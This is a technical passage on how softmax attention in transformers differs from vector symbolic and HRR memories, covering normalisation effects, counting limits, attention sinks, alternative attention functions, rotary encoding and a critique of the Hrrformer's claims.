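where $\tau$ is the temperature and $m$ stands for the competing items. While $m$ dominates the denominator, the response grows exponentially with similarity. Once the matching item dominates, the response levels off near 1.

Qiao fitted a straight line and an exponential to the softmax responses at five levels of competition, and the exponential fitted better at four. Over the widest range before saturation, in which the response grew 128-fold, the exponential had an $R^2$ of 0.9998 and the line 0.744. The exception was the lowest temperature, where the response had saturated and neither curve fitted well (0.903 for the exponential and 0.908 for the line), as the softmax formula also predicts.

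Suppose that in a single read, a hundred competing items score 0 and the target scores 8 on a perfect cue. A cue with a similarity of 0.25 gives the target 7% of the weight, 0.5 gives it 35%, 0.75 gives it 80%, and a perfect cue gives it 97%. Raising the similarity from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore adds 45 percentage points, but raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only 17. A linear read would rise by the same amount at each step, so a softmax response doesn't directly reveal how similar the cue was.

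Sparse distributed memory, an older model of memory, stores patterns at addresses in a high-dimensional space. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) shows that a stored pattern's influence in this model falls off almost exponentially with its distance from the cue. In this respect, attention is closer to sparse distributed memory than to HRR.

Qiao also tested bundles of two cues, one three times as strong as the other. After linear attention stored an outcome under the bundle, the strong cue evoked 3.04 times the response of the weak one, so the memory preserved the proportions of its key. Softmax gave a ratio of 1.00. It must do so whenever all the stored pairs carry the same value, because the attention weights sum to 1 and the read therefore returns that value for any cue.

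### When softmax is nearly linear

Small scores make the exponential nearly straight. For $n$ items whose scores are all close to zero, with a mean of $\bar s$,

$$\alpha_i \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{s_i - \bar s}{n}.$$

*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives this first-order expansion. The output is the average of the values plus a term linear in the query, so the linear term for a sum of two cues is the sum of their separate linear terms.

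Small scores make softmax attention nearly additive, but it needs large scores to be selective. If all the scores in the striped circle example are divided by ten, the summed cue gives weights of (0.31, 0.31, 0.38). Starting from uniform weights and adding the change each cue makes separately gives (0.32, 0.32, 0.37), so the sum of cues comes close to retrieving the sum of contents. But cue A on its own now gives red only 39% of the weight, compared with 33% if the query were ignored. In a memory of a hundred items, an item that scores 0.4 when the rest score 0 gets 1.5%.

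*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies how losing selectivity affects error. In its task, the correct output depends on a single token at a random position, and the model has to learn a hidden direction that identifies it. Softmax attention can reach the lowest error that any method could achieve, but linearised attention, with weights of 1 plus the score, can't. The proof assumes that the odds of one position being the relevant one, compared with another, depend exponentially on the difference between their projections on the hidden direction, which suits softmax very well. With limited training data, softmax no longer reaches the optimum, though it still does better than the linear version.

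Evidence from language models is consistent with this. Duranthon and colleagues reproduce results from a 2024 comparison by Shen and colleagues, who trained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Linear-time alternatives matched softmax on general language tasks but were consistently worse at retrieving a specific fact from a long text. The difference appears mainly in tasks that depend on finding one item, which may explain why an approximate softmax performed about as well as the real one in work cited by *Optimal Attention Temperature*.

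Training can produce a mostly linear read from softmax heads when a task calls for one. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer models on sequences of 40 example pairs, each with a five-number input and an output that was a linear function of it plus noise. The model had to predict the output for a new input. In two-head models, one head learned to give more weight to similar inputs and the other to dissimilar ones, and the model subtracted the second head's average from the first's. The subtraction cancels the plain average, which appears in both heads, and every even-order term in the expansion, leaving mostly the linear term.

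These heads multiplied the dot products by about 0.13, compared with 0.52 in a model with a single head. For such inputs, that makes a typical score about 0.3 instead of 1.2. The output weights were larger, about 3.5 instead of 1.4, which made up for the weaker signal. The paired heads also predicted better than the single head, and they approximated one step of gradient descent, whose prediction is linear in the new input. A model can therefore get a nearly additive read from softmax, but this takes two heads with small scores, and neither head singles out an item.

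Softmax attention also becomes more like linear attention as a prompt grows, if the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero (*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, 2025). Weighting normally distributed keys by $e^{q\cdot k}$ shifts their mean from zero to $\Sigma q$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, without changing the shape of the distribution. If each value is a linear function of its key, the weighted average of the values is therefore linear in the query, even when the scores are large. Role–filler memories don't meet this condition, because the vector for red bears no systematic relation to the key for colour. When values are independent of their keys, shifting the keys doesn't change the average value, so in the limit of a very long prompt every query returns the same answer.

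## Normalisation: how stored items compete for a fixed total

The exponential governs how a head responds to a sum of cues. The division that follows governs how the head responds when the contents of its memory change. The denominator is the sum of all the exponentials, called the partition sum:

$$Z(q) = \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

The softmax denominator sums over all the items, so adding, removing or copying one changes the weights of all the others. In a vector symbolic read, the other terms would not change.

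### Merging two contexts

Suppose contexts $A$ and $B$ hold separate sets of keys and values. For a query $q$, a head reading them separately would return $o_A$ and $o_B$, with partition sums $Z_A$ and $Z_B$. A head that reads both contexts at once returns

$$o_{AB}(q) = \frac{Z_A(q)\,o_A(q) + Z_B(q)\,o_B(q)}{Z_A(q) + Z_B(q)}.$$

A vector symbolic memory instead returns the sum of the two reads. In softmax attention, the numerators $Z_A o_A$ and $Z_B o_B$ add exactly, and so do the partition sums, but the ratio of numerator to partition sum does not. Fast implementations of attention use the additivity of these sums to process a long text in blocks, keeping a running partition sum.

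In the red circle example, a query for colour scores 4 on its own key and 0 on the other two, so $Z_A$ is 56.6. If the second context holds three unrelated items that score 0, the first context keeps 95% of the weight. If it holds a hundred, the first context keeps 36%. An HRR memory would return the first context's answer at full strength in both cases, though crosstalk from a hundred extra pairs would obscure it.

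The proportions also depend on the query. A query that matches something in $B$ shifts most of the weight to $B$, so no fixed pair of coefficients describes the merged read. If both contexts return red, the merged read returns one copy of red, whereas a vector symbolic read returns two.

Ghriss and Chakraborty derive the case in which the second context is a single new item, for linear attention with a denominator. The new output is a weighted average of the old output and the new value. They describe the denominator as a gate that needs no parameters. The same formula holds for softmax attention, because the derivation requires only non-negative weights and division by their sum.

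The merging formula applies to fixed keys and values. In a transformer, however, from the second layer onwards, the keys and values of a second text may depend on the first text.

### Deleting an item

Removing item $j$ takes its exponential out of the denominator, so every other weight rises by the same factor:

$$\alpha_i' = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_j}.$$

Softmax turns scores of (4, 2, 0) into weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Removing the first item raises the second weight to 0.88 and the third to 0.12, about 7.5 times their earlier values, while the ratio between them stays at 7.4. Subtracting a bound pair from a vector symbolic memory removes one term and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. For example, a linear memory with the same raw scores goes from $4v_1 + 2v_2$ to $2v_2$.

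Deleting an item raises the weights of the remaining items by an amount that depends on the deleted item's weight. Removing an item with 1% of the total weight raises each of the others by about 1%, while removing the dominant item can make a previously negligible one dominate the output. An ablation study that deletes a token therefore measures this redistribution along with the token's own contribution.

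Items in a softmax memory compete only when the head reads them, whereas the delta rule makes items compete during writing. Qiao shows this by comparing the delta rule with Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 model of animal conditioning, which uses the same equation. In that model, an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. This effect is called blocking. Under the delta rule, with perpendicular cues and a write strength of 0.5, five pairings of the first cue with an outcome block 97% of the association the second cue would otherwise acquire. Softmax attention shows no blocking because it stores each key and value as a separate entry, so an old entry can't stop the head from storing a new one.

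### Storing a pair twice

Storing a pair twice doubles its contribution to a vector symbolic read. In softmax, storing an item $c$ times has the same effect as adding $\ln c$ to its score. For the colour query, storing the colour-red pair twice raises red's share from 96.5% to 98.2%.

An attention head's output preserves the proportions of its inputs but not their amounts, so copying every item equally often leaves the output unchanged. Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, point out that $r$ copies of a whole pattern multiply both the numerator and the denominator by $r$, which cancels.

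This matters for counting. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) considers a sequence followed by an exact copy of itself. Every token occurs twice as often as in the original sequence, but a transformer layer without position information gives the same output for both. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of "10" and "1100", which a model without position information can't tell apart if every token can attend to every other.

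A softmax head can still convey a count if the context contains one item that appears a fixed number of times. Yehudai and colleagues describe a head that attends only to copies of the query token. With $c$ copies, each gets a weight of $1/c$, and a marker on the query token's own value carries that fraction to the next part of the network. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) uses the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) as the fixed item, so its weight falls as the count rises. But $1/c$ changes less as $c$ grows, falling by 0.5 from one copy to two and by 0.0024 from 20 to 21. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a standard feed-forward layer needs a width proportional to the context length to turn $1/c$ back into $c$ accurately enough.

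Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, measure this cost for a single head that counts the spaces in a string ending with a boundary token. A fixed linear function of the head's output, rounded to the nearest integer, has to equal the count. In linear attention every space adds the same vector, so the head counts exactly with parameters that don't depend on the maximum length $L$. In softmax attention, $n$ spaces move the output a fraction

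$$\frac{n}{n+\gamma}$$

of the way from the boundary token's vector to the vector for a space, where $\gamma$ is the boundary token's exponential divided by that of one space. The steps shrink as $n$ grows. A large $\gamma$ makes them nearly equal but also tiny, and the linear function then has to magnify them. If it multiplies the fraction by $\gamma$, a string of 100 spaces gives 50 when $\gamma$ is 100, and 99.5 when $\gamma$ is 20,000. In general $\gamma$ must grow as $L^2$, and the longest parameter vector in proportion to $L$.

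Layer normalisation after the head lets the parameters grow more slowly, even though it rescales the output to a fixed length. Dividing a vector by a number doesn't change its direction, so normalisation cancels the softmax denominator and divides by the vector's own length instead. That length depends on the square of the count. If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the boundary token, they increase the softmax denominator by 10% but the length by only 0.5%. With a learned rescaling, the parameters then need to grow only as $L^{3/4}$. These results show that such parameters exist, but don't guarantee that training will find them.

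*Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) tested whether small encoders could count the cells of each colour in a grid. A standard encoder failed, while one without softmax and layer normalisation scored 100% on every test, including on grids larger than those in its training data.

The evidence doesn't support normalisation very well as an explanation for the counting errors of language models. Yehudai and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B counted much worse as the sequence grew, while Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini degraded more slowly. They explain the errors mainly by crowding. Once the vocabulary exceeds the number of dimensions, the vectors for different tokens must overlap, which is called crosstalk in vector symbolic terms.

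*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) examines the internal vectors of five small Llama and Qwen models. Asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and the 3B model answered 14. But a linear probe, which is a regression on the model's internal vectors, recovered the correct count from the 1B model at every layer after the embedding, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. A feed-forward block late in the network overwrote the correct count with the wrong answer, and disabling that block changed the output, so the error does not come from the softmax read.

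However, the probe doesn't show that attention preserves multiplicity. The lists contained only the repeated word, so the count rose with the length of the prompt, which a model can compute from position information. When one of the ten words was "banana", all five models miscounted the apples.

### One key with two values

A key can also occur twice with different values, like the colour of the repainted circle. Linear attention then returns red plus blue, while softmax gives the two entries equal weight and returns about half of each, so neither result shows which value is current.

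In July 2026, Ghriss and Chakraborty reported a test of this. They wrote each key twice, with a different value each time, and asked for the latest value. Training used 4 to 32 keys, and the test used 64 to 384. The table gives the share of correct answers and the number of values each fixed-size memory holds.

| Model | 64 keys | 128 keys | 256 keys | 384 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax without position information | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
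| Softmax with rotary encoding | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| DeltaNet (8,192) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| DeltaNet (65,536) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Linear attention, squared scores (266,240) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| The same with the delta rule (266,240) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Softmax without positions stays near 0.5 even with 384 keys, as expected for a head that reliably retrieves both values of a key but has no information about their order. Linear attention with squared scores does the same.

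Rotary encoding makes the two occurrences of a key distinguishable by position. This solves the problem near the training range, but with 384 keys accuracy falls to 0.16, well below the score without positions, so the model must often be failing to retrieve either value. A faster rotation lowered accuracy further, to 0.025. Ghriss and Chakraborty add that a model trained this way learns to favour recent entries, which causes errors when a question concerns the earlier one.

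The delta rule instead removes the old value, and how well it works depends on the size of the memory. The smaller DeltaNet's performance drops almost as steeply as the rotary model's, while the largest delta-rule memory is nearly perfect throughout.

### A cue that matches nothing

When Plate queried his HRR memory for the object of "John ate", the result resembled none of the stored items. In attention, a query perpendicular to every key has the same effect as a zero query. The linear read is zero, and the softmax read is the plain average of all the values. For three perpendicular values of equal length, that average has a cosine of 0.58 with each. If the values are red, circle and small, the next layer receives a vector that partly resembles all three, whereas an HRR read with no matching item would resemble noise.

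Raising or lowering all the scores together doesn't help either. Add the same vector $c$ to every key, and each score changes by the same amount $\delta = q\cdot c/\sqrt{d_k}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_i+\delta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+\delta}} = \frac{e^{\delta}e^{s_i}}{e^{\delta}\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \alpha_i.$$

A bound sum does change. In linear attention,

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i + c)^{\top} q = Wq + (c\cdot q)\sum_i v_i,$$

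so if $c\cdot q$ is 2, the read gains twice red, twice circle and twice small. In HRR, the extra term is $r^* \circledast c \circledast \sum_i f_i$, the sum of all the fillers bound to two further vectors.

*The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) applies the same cancellation to tokens that share a component. The component drops out of the keys but not out of the queries, because its dot product with each key is different. To cancel, a vector must be the same in every key when the dot product is taken. If it is added before rotary encoding, the encoding rotates it by a different angle at each position, so it no longer cancels.

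Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so scores of (−10, −10, −10) and (10, 10, 10) give identical weights. The weights indicate which item matches best, but not whether that match is poor. Plate required a cleanup memory to signal when no stored item is close enough.

### Attention sinks as a learned null response

A model can avoid this by keeping one item that matches by default and contributes almost nothing. Suppose the red circle memory gains an item with a zero value that scores 4 for every query. A query that scores 0 on the three real keys then gives them only 5% of the weight in total, and the output is close to zero. A query that scores 8 on the colour key still gives red 98%. The extra item works as a threshold and also restores an absolute scale, since shifting the real keys' scores while the extra item's score stays fixed changes the weights.

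Trained transformers have something much like this. Many heads put most of their weight on one token, usually the first, regardless of its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, finds these attention sinks in language models, image models and models that combine the two. It reports that a widely discussed explanation attributes them to softmax, which has to distribute its weight even when no key is relevant.

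*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is necessary for one task. Each sequence begins with a BOS token and contains one trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding BOS. Everywhere else it must output zero. In any single-layer softmax model with small enough error, nearly all the attention weight at every non-trigger position must, with high probability, go to BOS.

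The proof is by contradiction. If a noticeable share of the weight goes to ordinary tokens at a position where the output must be zero, the model has to map those tokens' values to nearly zero. But then it has nothing left to average at the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position, and in Ran-Milo's four-layer models some heads had none. ReLU attention, which replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't normalise the weights, solves the task exactly without a sink, and trained ReLU models didn't develop one.

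The task is artificial, and BOS is the obvious place for unwanted weight because it is the only token without content. But Ran-Milo cites heads in real models that behave the same way. Barbero and colleagues described one in Gemma 7B in 2025 that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS. Guo and colleagues found another in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and mostly dormant on Wikipedia text.

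Other researchers explain sinks without reference to a null response. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace them to differences in variance. Attention reduces the variance of values by averaging them, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its variance isn't reduced. Feed-forward layers then amplify the difference. Li and colleagues created sinks at arbitrary positions by changing which tokens a chosen token could attend to, or by amplifying its variance. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that a sink forms at the first position within two layers even without a BOS token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the next steps, in which a few very large activations pass through normalisation and become nearly identical keys that queries in some heads persistently match.

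These accounts mainly explain how one token stands out and why it is usually the first. They are compatible with Ran-Milo's explanation of how such a token is useful to a head. But the interventions of Li and colleagues show that a sink can appear for structural reasons, so a sink doesn't prove that the head is using it to output almost nothing. The finding that sinks disappear under ReLU is better evidence for the role of normalisation, though it comes mostly from small models.

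The null response also carries some content. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process sound and video as well as text, describes the sink's value as a shared bias added to all outputs. Suppressing the strongest dimension of the sink keys moved attention away from the sinks and made two models perform worse. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing BOS can badly degrade a model trained with it, even though many of the heads that attend to it seem to contribute little.

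### Alternatives to the division

Changes to the softmax formula restore different properties of unbinding.

| Read | Contexts add, and deletion leaves other weights alone | Copying every item doubles the output | An unmatched cue returns about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | No | No |
| Softmax with an output gate | No | No | If the current token reveals it |
| Softmax with a constant in the denominator | Only at very low scores | Only at very low scores | If scores are low enough |
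| Softmax with an $L_p$ denominator | No | Partly | No |
| Sigmoid | Yes | Yes | Nearly, with a negative bias |
| ReLU, undivided | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no score is positive |

An output gate multiplies the head's result by a factor between 0 and 1. This lets the head output almost nothing without a sink, and Ran-Milo notes, citing Qiu and colleagues (2025), that sinks don't appear in gated attention. But if the network computes the gate from the current token alone, the gate can depend on whether that token needs this head, not on whether the memory holds an answer, because a query for colour is the same whether or not any colour is stored. The softmax weights also still sum to 1, so they can't all shrink at once. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) rescales the weights themselves to remove this constraint.

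Adding a constant to the denominator, which Miller proposed in 2023, gives

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is the same as adding a permanent item with a score of 0 and a value of zero, so it supplies the null response without occupying a token. Unlike the gate, this response depends on what the memory contains. A hundred items that score 0 would still take 99% of the weight, and they must all score about −7.5 before their total falls to 5%. Shifting all the head's keys can lower the scores this far, because adding a constant to every score now changes the weights. While the sum of the items' exponentials is small compared with 1, the denominator hardly changes and the read is nearly additive over items. Once an item matches well, the items compete again. With scores of (4, 2, 0), deleting the first item still raises the second item's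 weight from 0.12 to 0.79.

Yu and Ha restore part of the multiplicity by replacing the sum of the exponentials in softmax's denominator with their $L_p$ norm, the $p$-th root of the sum of their $p$-th powers. This is ordinary softmax at $p=1$, but for larger $p$, $r$ copies of the whole context multiply the output by $r^{1-1/p}$. At $p=1.1$, the value they chose for models of changing networks, two copies raise the output by 6.5% and ten copies by 23%. Predictions of future links improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In another application, layer normalisation after the head could erase the increase in scale. The change does not solve the problem of the unmatched cue and even amplifies its output, because the scale grows as the weights spread out.

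Sigmoid attention goes further. It passes each score, plus a bias $b$, through a function that rises from 0 to 1:

$$o = \sum_i \sigma(s_i + b)\,v_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

In sigmoid attention, no item's weight depends on the other items, so merging, deletion and copying work as they do in a vector symbolic memory. With scores of (4, 2, 0) and a bias of −3, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05, and deleting the first item leaves the second at 0.27. The bias has to be negative because without it an unmatched item that scores 0 would get a weight of 0.5. If the bias also depends on the length of the context, merging two contexts changes the weights, as it does with softmax. The read is still not linear in the query, because the sigmoid is nonlinear.

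ReLU attention returns exactly zero when no score is positive, and doubling the query doubles the output. But for his averaging task, Ran-Milo had to divide the ReLU weights by the number of positions, because repeating the input would otherwise double the answer. With that division, merging two contexts averages their reads, as it does in softmax attention, but weights them by the contexts' lengths instead of by how well they match the query.

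## What attention has in place of an approximate inverse

Sigmoid and ReLU attention make the read additive over stored items, but they still differ from vector symbolic memory in a more basic way. Unbinding reverses a multiplication, and an attention head has no product to reverse because it never multiplies a key by its value. It keeps the two as separate vectors in the same row of a cache that holds the keys and values of the text so far.

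### Pairing by position

If you shuffle the cached values but not the keys, the query for colour may return circle, even though the cache still holds the same vectors. If you shuffle both in the same way, the output doesn't change. An HRR memory has no rows to shuffle, because the pairing is encoded in the vector itself.

It helps to treat the row numbers as roles. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. With the scaling constant absorbed into the query, the cache and the read are

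$$K = \sum_i e_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad V = \sum_i e_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad o = V^{\top}\,\text{softmax}(Kq).$$

The last step is unbinding in the strict sense. The vectors $e_i$ are orthonormal, so each is its own exact inverse, and $V^{\top}e_i$ returns $v_i$ without crosstalk. But the role in this step is a row number. The head gets from the cue to a row by comparing the query with every key, and the comparison inverts nothing. Softmax is applied between the two matrices, which prevents them from being multiplied directly. Without it, the row numbers cancel, and the product $V^{\top}K = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$ is the memory of linear attention.

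Dhayalkar places the binding in the attention weights, which he says measure "the binding strength between a query role and stored roles". A bound pair depends on both its role and its filler, but on this description a weight depends only on roles. Replacing the filler red with blue under the same key leaves the weight unchanged.

### Reading in one direction

Circular convolution is commutative, so an HRR memory also works in reverse. Convolving the memory of the small red circle with the involution of red gives roughly colour, with as much noise as in the other direction. A matrix memory needs a transpose:

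$$W^{\top}\,\text{red} = \sum_i k_i\,(v_i^{\top}\,\text{red}),$$

which is exactly the colour key if the values are orthonormal.

The cache of a softmax head contains enough information for the same reverse read, which would compare red with every value and average the keys under the resulting weights. A transformer head can't do this because it compares queries only with keys and averages only values. Separate learned matrices produce the keys and the values, so a query that matches the colour key has no particular resemblance to red. To find out which attribute is red, the model needs a different key matrix that extracts the filler from a token's vector and a different value matrix that extracts the role, and learning the forward read doesn't supply either one.

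Nor can a later step bind the output to the query again and get the memory back. In HRR this works exactly if the role $r$ is unitary:

$$r \circledast (r^{*} \circledast m) = m.$$

Unbinding a value from a vector symbolic memory leaves crosstalk, which is the rest of the memory in scrambled form, and binding with the same key unscrambles it. When a softmax attention head reads a cache that holds only one key-value pair, the pair's weight has to be 1, so the output is just the value and carries no information about the query or the key.

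One could rebuild the memory one pair at a time, reading each value with its own query and storing the result under the old key. Linear attention with orthonormal keys reproduces its memory matrix exactly. In a softmax head where each query scores 4 on its own key and 0 on the other two, the entry for colour is 96.5% red after one pass and 72% red after ten, with circle and small making up the rest. HRR can also lose accuracy over repeated passes, but it has a cleanup memory to correct the result between passes.

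A bound pair in HRR can be bound again, an advantage that Dhayalkar calls a closed algebra. Transformers do something similar in practice by adding the head's output to the token's running vector, from which the next layer computes new keys and values. A retrieved filler can therefore become part of a larger structure, but learned matrices build that structure, and no algebraic identity guarantees that a later layer can take it apart.

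### The convex hull

Attention weights are never negative and sum to 1, so a head can leave a value out of its output but can't subtract it. The output always lies in the convex hull of the values, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For red, circle and small, the hull is a triangle with the three vectors at its corners, and circle minus red lies outside it. If the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the nearest point in the triangle is circle itself, at a distance of 1 from circle minus red.

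The learned output matrix that follows the head can reverse the sign of the whole result, but it reverses red and circle together, so it doesn't produce a difference between them either.

With many stored items, the hull may contain the vector that the model needs. If the values are random vectors with 128 elements, drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, then 256 of them surround the zero vector half the time. When they do, their hull contains a short vector in every direction, including that of circle minus red. But to output that vector, the head would have to average many unrelated values, and a single query would have to produce exactly the right weights.

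The restriction applies to one head. A layer adds up the outputs of several, and two heads with opposite output matrices give a difference, as in the linear regression models of He and colleagues. The Differential Transformer, a design from 2024, subtracts inside the head. It computes two softmax patterns over the same values and takes a multiple of the second from the first:

$$o = \sum_i (\alpha_i - \lambda\,\alpha_i')\,v_i.$$

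Suppose the first pattern comes from a query for shape and the second from a query for colour, each with a score of 4 on its own key and 0 elsewhere. With $\lambda = 1$, the head returns 0.947 times circle minus 0.947 times red. Small cancels because both patterns give it the same weight. The result is close to what an HRR memory returns for the shape cue minus the colour cue. If neither query matches anything, both patterns are uniform and the output is zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the output would instead be half the plain average.

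Negative weights remove the convex hull restriction and can supply a null response, but they don't make the read linear. Within each pattern, adding two cues still multiplies their weights, and each weight is still divided by a sum over all the items. The subtraction happens only after both reads are finished. Linear attention without a feature map doesn't need a second pattern, since its weights are raw dot products, which can already be negative.

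### An exact inverse inside the score

Most of the attention formula has no inverse to offer, but rotary position encoding does. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let $R_n$ be the rotation for position $n$. Turning the pairs back by the same angles undoes it exactly, so $R_n^{-1} = R_n^{\top}$, and the dot product of a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$ is

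$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q\cdot(R_m^{-1}R_n k) = q\cdot(R_{n-m}\,k).$$

For example, suppose a pair of numbers is rotated by 30 degrees per position. The key $(1, 0)$ at position 3 becomes $(0, 1)$, and the query $(1, 0)$ at position 5 becomes $(-0.87, 0.5)$. Their dot product is 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees, which is the rotation for a distance of two positions.

This rotation is closer to binding with a unitary role than to the permutations that mark order in vector symbolic systems, although proponents of the analogy compare it to those permutations. A unitary role only shifts the phases of the Fourier components, just as $R_n$ rotates each pair of numbers, and the role's involution shifts them back. Rotating the key therefore binds it to a position. Rotating the query unbinds the query's own position from the key, leaving the distance between the two tokens.

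A transformer with rotary encoding does contain a binding operation with a true inverse, but it binds a position to a key. In the standard form, the values don't rotate, and the head reduces each rotated key to a single score before it uses any value. Inverting the rotation recovers the original key from the cache, but it doesn't recover the filler from the key.

### The Hrrformer

Alam and colleagues built the missing product into the attention layer of their model, the Hrrformer. They wanted to detect malware in sequences of 100,000 or more raw bytes, where comparing every query with every key takes too much time and memory. They presented the model at a workshop in August 2022 and published a revised version at ICML in 2023.

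For a sequence of $T$ tokens, with a dagger for the exact inverse, the bound sum and the vector that each query retrieves from it are

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{T} k_i \circledast v_i, \qquad \hat v_t = q_t^{\dagger} \circledast m.$$

This is Plate's memory, apart from the choice of inverse and the use of learned vectors, which needn't have the random distribution that his analysis requires. The next two steps turn the retrieved vectors into weights:

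$$a_t = \cos(v_t, \hat v_t), \qquad w = \text{softmax}(a_1, \dots, a_T).$$

The output at position $t$ is $w_t v_t$.

The cosine compares each retrieved vector only with the value at the same position. Suppose the query at position 5 matches the key at position 2. Unbinding gives roughly $v_2$, plus noise. The layer compares this with $v_5$, and the score is near zero unless the two values are alike. The output at position 5 is always a multiple of $v_5$, so even a perfect retrieval wouldn't bring $v_2$ there. An ordinary attention head is meant to bring in values from other positions.

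Alam and colleagues offer a proof that the layer approximates an interaction between all queries and all keys. The proof uses distributivity to move the query inside the sum, but it also changes the query's index from $q_t$ to $q_i$, which distributivity doesn't permit. With the correct index, each query still interacts with every key, because $m$ contains all the keys. But the layer reduces these interactions to $T$ scores, whereas ordinary attention has $T^2$. For 1,024 tokens, that is 1,024 weights per head instead of about a million.

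The smaller number of weights makes the model fast. On the Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with long inputs, the Hrrformer averaged 60.83% over five tasks with several layers and 59.97% with one. In the paper's conclusion, the higher figure is given for a single layer. The standard transformer scored 54.39%, and the best model, Luna-256, scored 61.95%. All the models failed a sixth task. The Hrrformer trained for 20 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the others, whose scores came from earlier publications. Alam and colleagues report that it ran 28 times as fast as Luna-256, but this compares a one-layer Hrrformer with a six-layer Luna-256. With several layers, the Hrrformer was about 10 times as fast.

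They ran all the models themselves, each with one layer, on EMBER, a malware benchmark with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of bytes. A dash means the model ran out of memory or time.

| Model | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 86.74 | 88.43 | – | – |
| H-Transformer-1D | 85.45 | 90.14 | 90.48 | – |
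| Performer | 88.91 | 89.06 | 85.68 | – |
| F-Net | 80.87 | 83.55 | 86.00 | 86.40 |
| Hrrformer | 88.07 | 90.59 | 91.03 | 89.46 |

F-Net, the only other model to handle the longest sequences, replaces attention with a fixed Fourier transform that mixes the tokens. The Hrrformer outperforms F-Net, which suggests that the learned weights help.

These results are good for a fast sequence classifier, but they are weak evidence about unbinding. Every task uses one label for a whole sequence, and none requires the model to deliver a particular filler to a particular position. On the Long Range Arena, the network also averages the encoder's outputs over all positions before it classifies. This averaging roughly supplies the sum over positions that the layer lacks, but only once per sequence rather than once per query.

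### Does softmax remove the noise?

The Hrrformer did no better than random guessing until it had the softmax step. Alam and colleagues attribute the improvement to softmax removing noise from the scores. They argue that the noise has a similar magnitude for every item, and softmax ignores a constant added to every score. The 2022 workshop version of their paper doesn't contain this argument.

Softmax's shift invariance removes noise only if the noise is identical for all items, not just similar in magnitude. For example, true scores of (1, 0, 0) give weights of (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), and adding 0.2 to every score leaves these weights unchanged. If the noise is instead −0.2 on the first item and +0.2 on the others, its magnitude is the same for every item, but the weights become (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). The crosstalk in an HRR read also differs from item to item, in both sign and size, even though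 in Plate's 512-element example the noise in the dot products has a similar spread for every wrong item.

The derivation behind the claim assumes the constant that it needs. Alam and colleagues write out the response of a two-element memory to two different noisy queries and point out that the same terms appear in both. They then ask the reader to imagine that this amounts to a constant added to each score. For a memory with elements $m_0$ and $m_1$ and a query $x$, their expression is

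$$\frac{x_0 m_0 - x_1 m_1}{(x_0 - x_1)(x_0 + x_1)}.$$

The terms $m_0$ and $m_1$ are common to all queries, but each query multiplies and divides them by different numbers. If both terms equal 1, the response is $1/(x_0 + x_1)$, so the query $(0.9, 0.1)$ gives 1 and $(0.3, 0.1)$ gives 2.5, and softmax doesn't cancel this difference. The expression is also a dot product of the memory with the inverted query, whereas the model passes cosines to softmax. Noise that lengthens $\hat v_t$ shrinks the cosine, and softmax isn't invariant to scaling, even by a factor that all the scores share.

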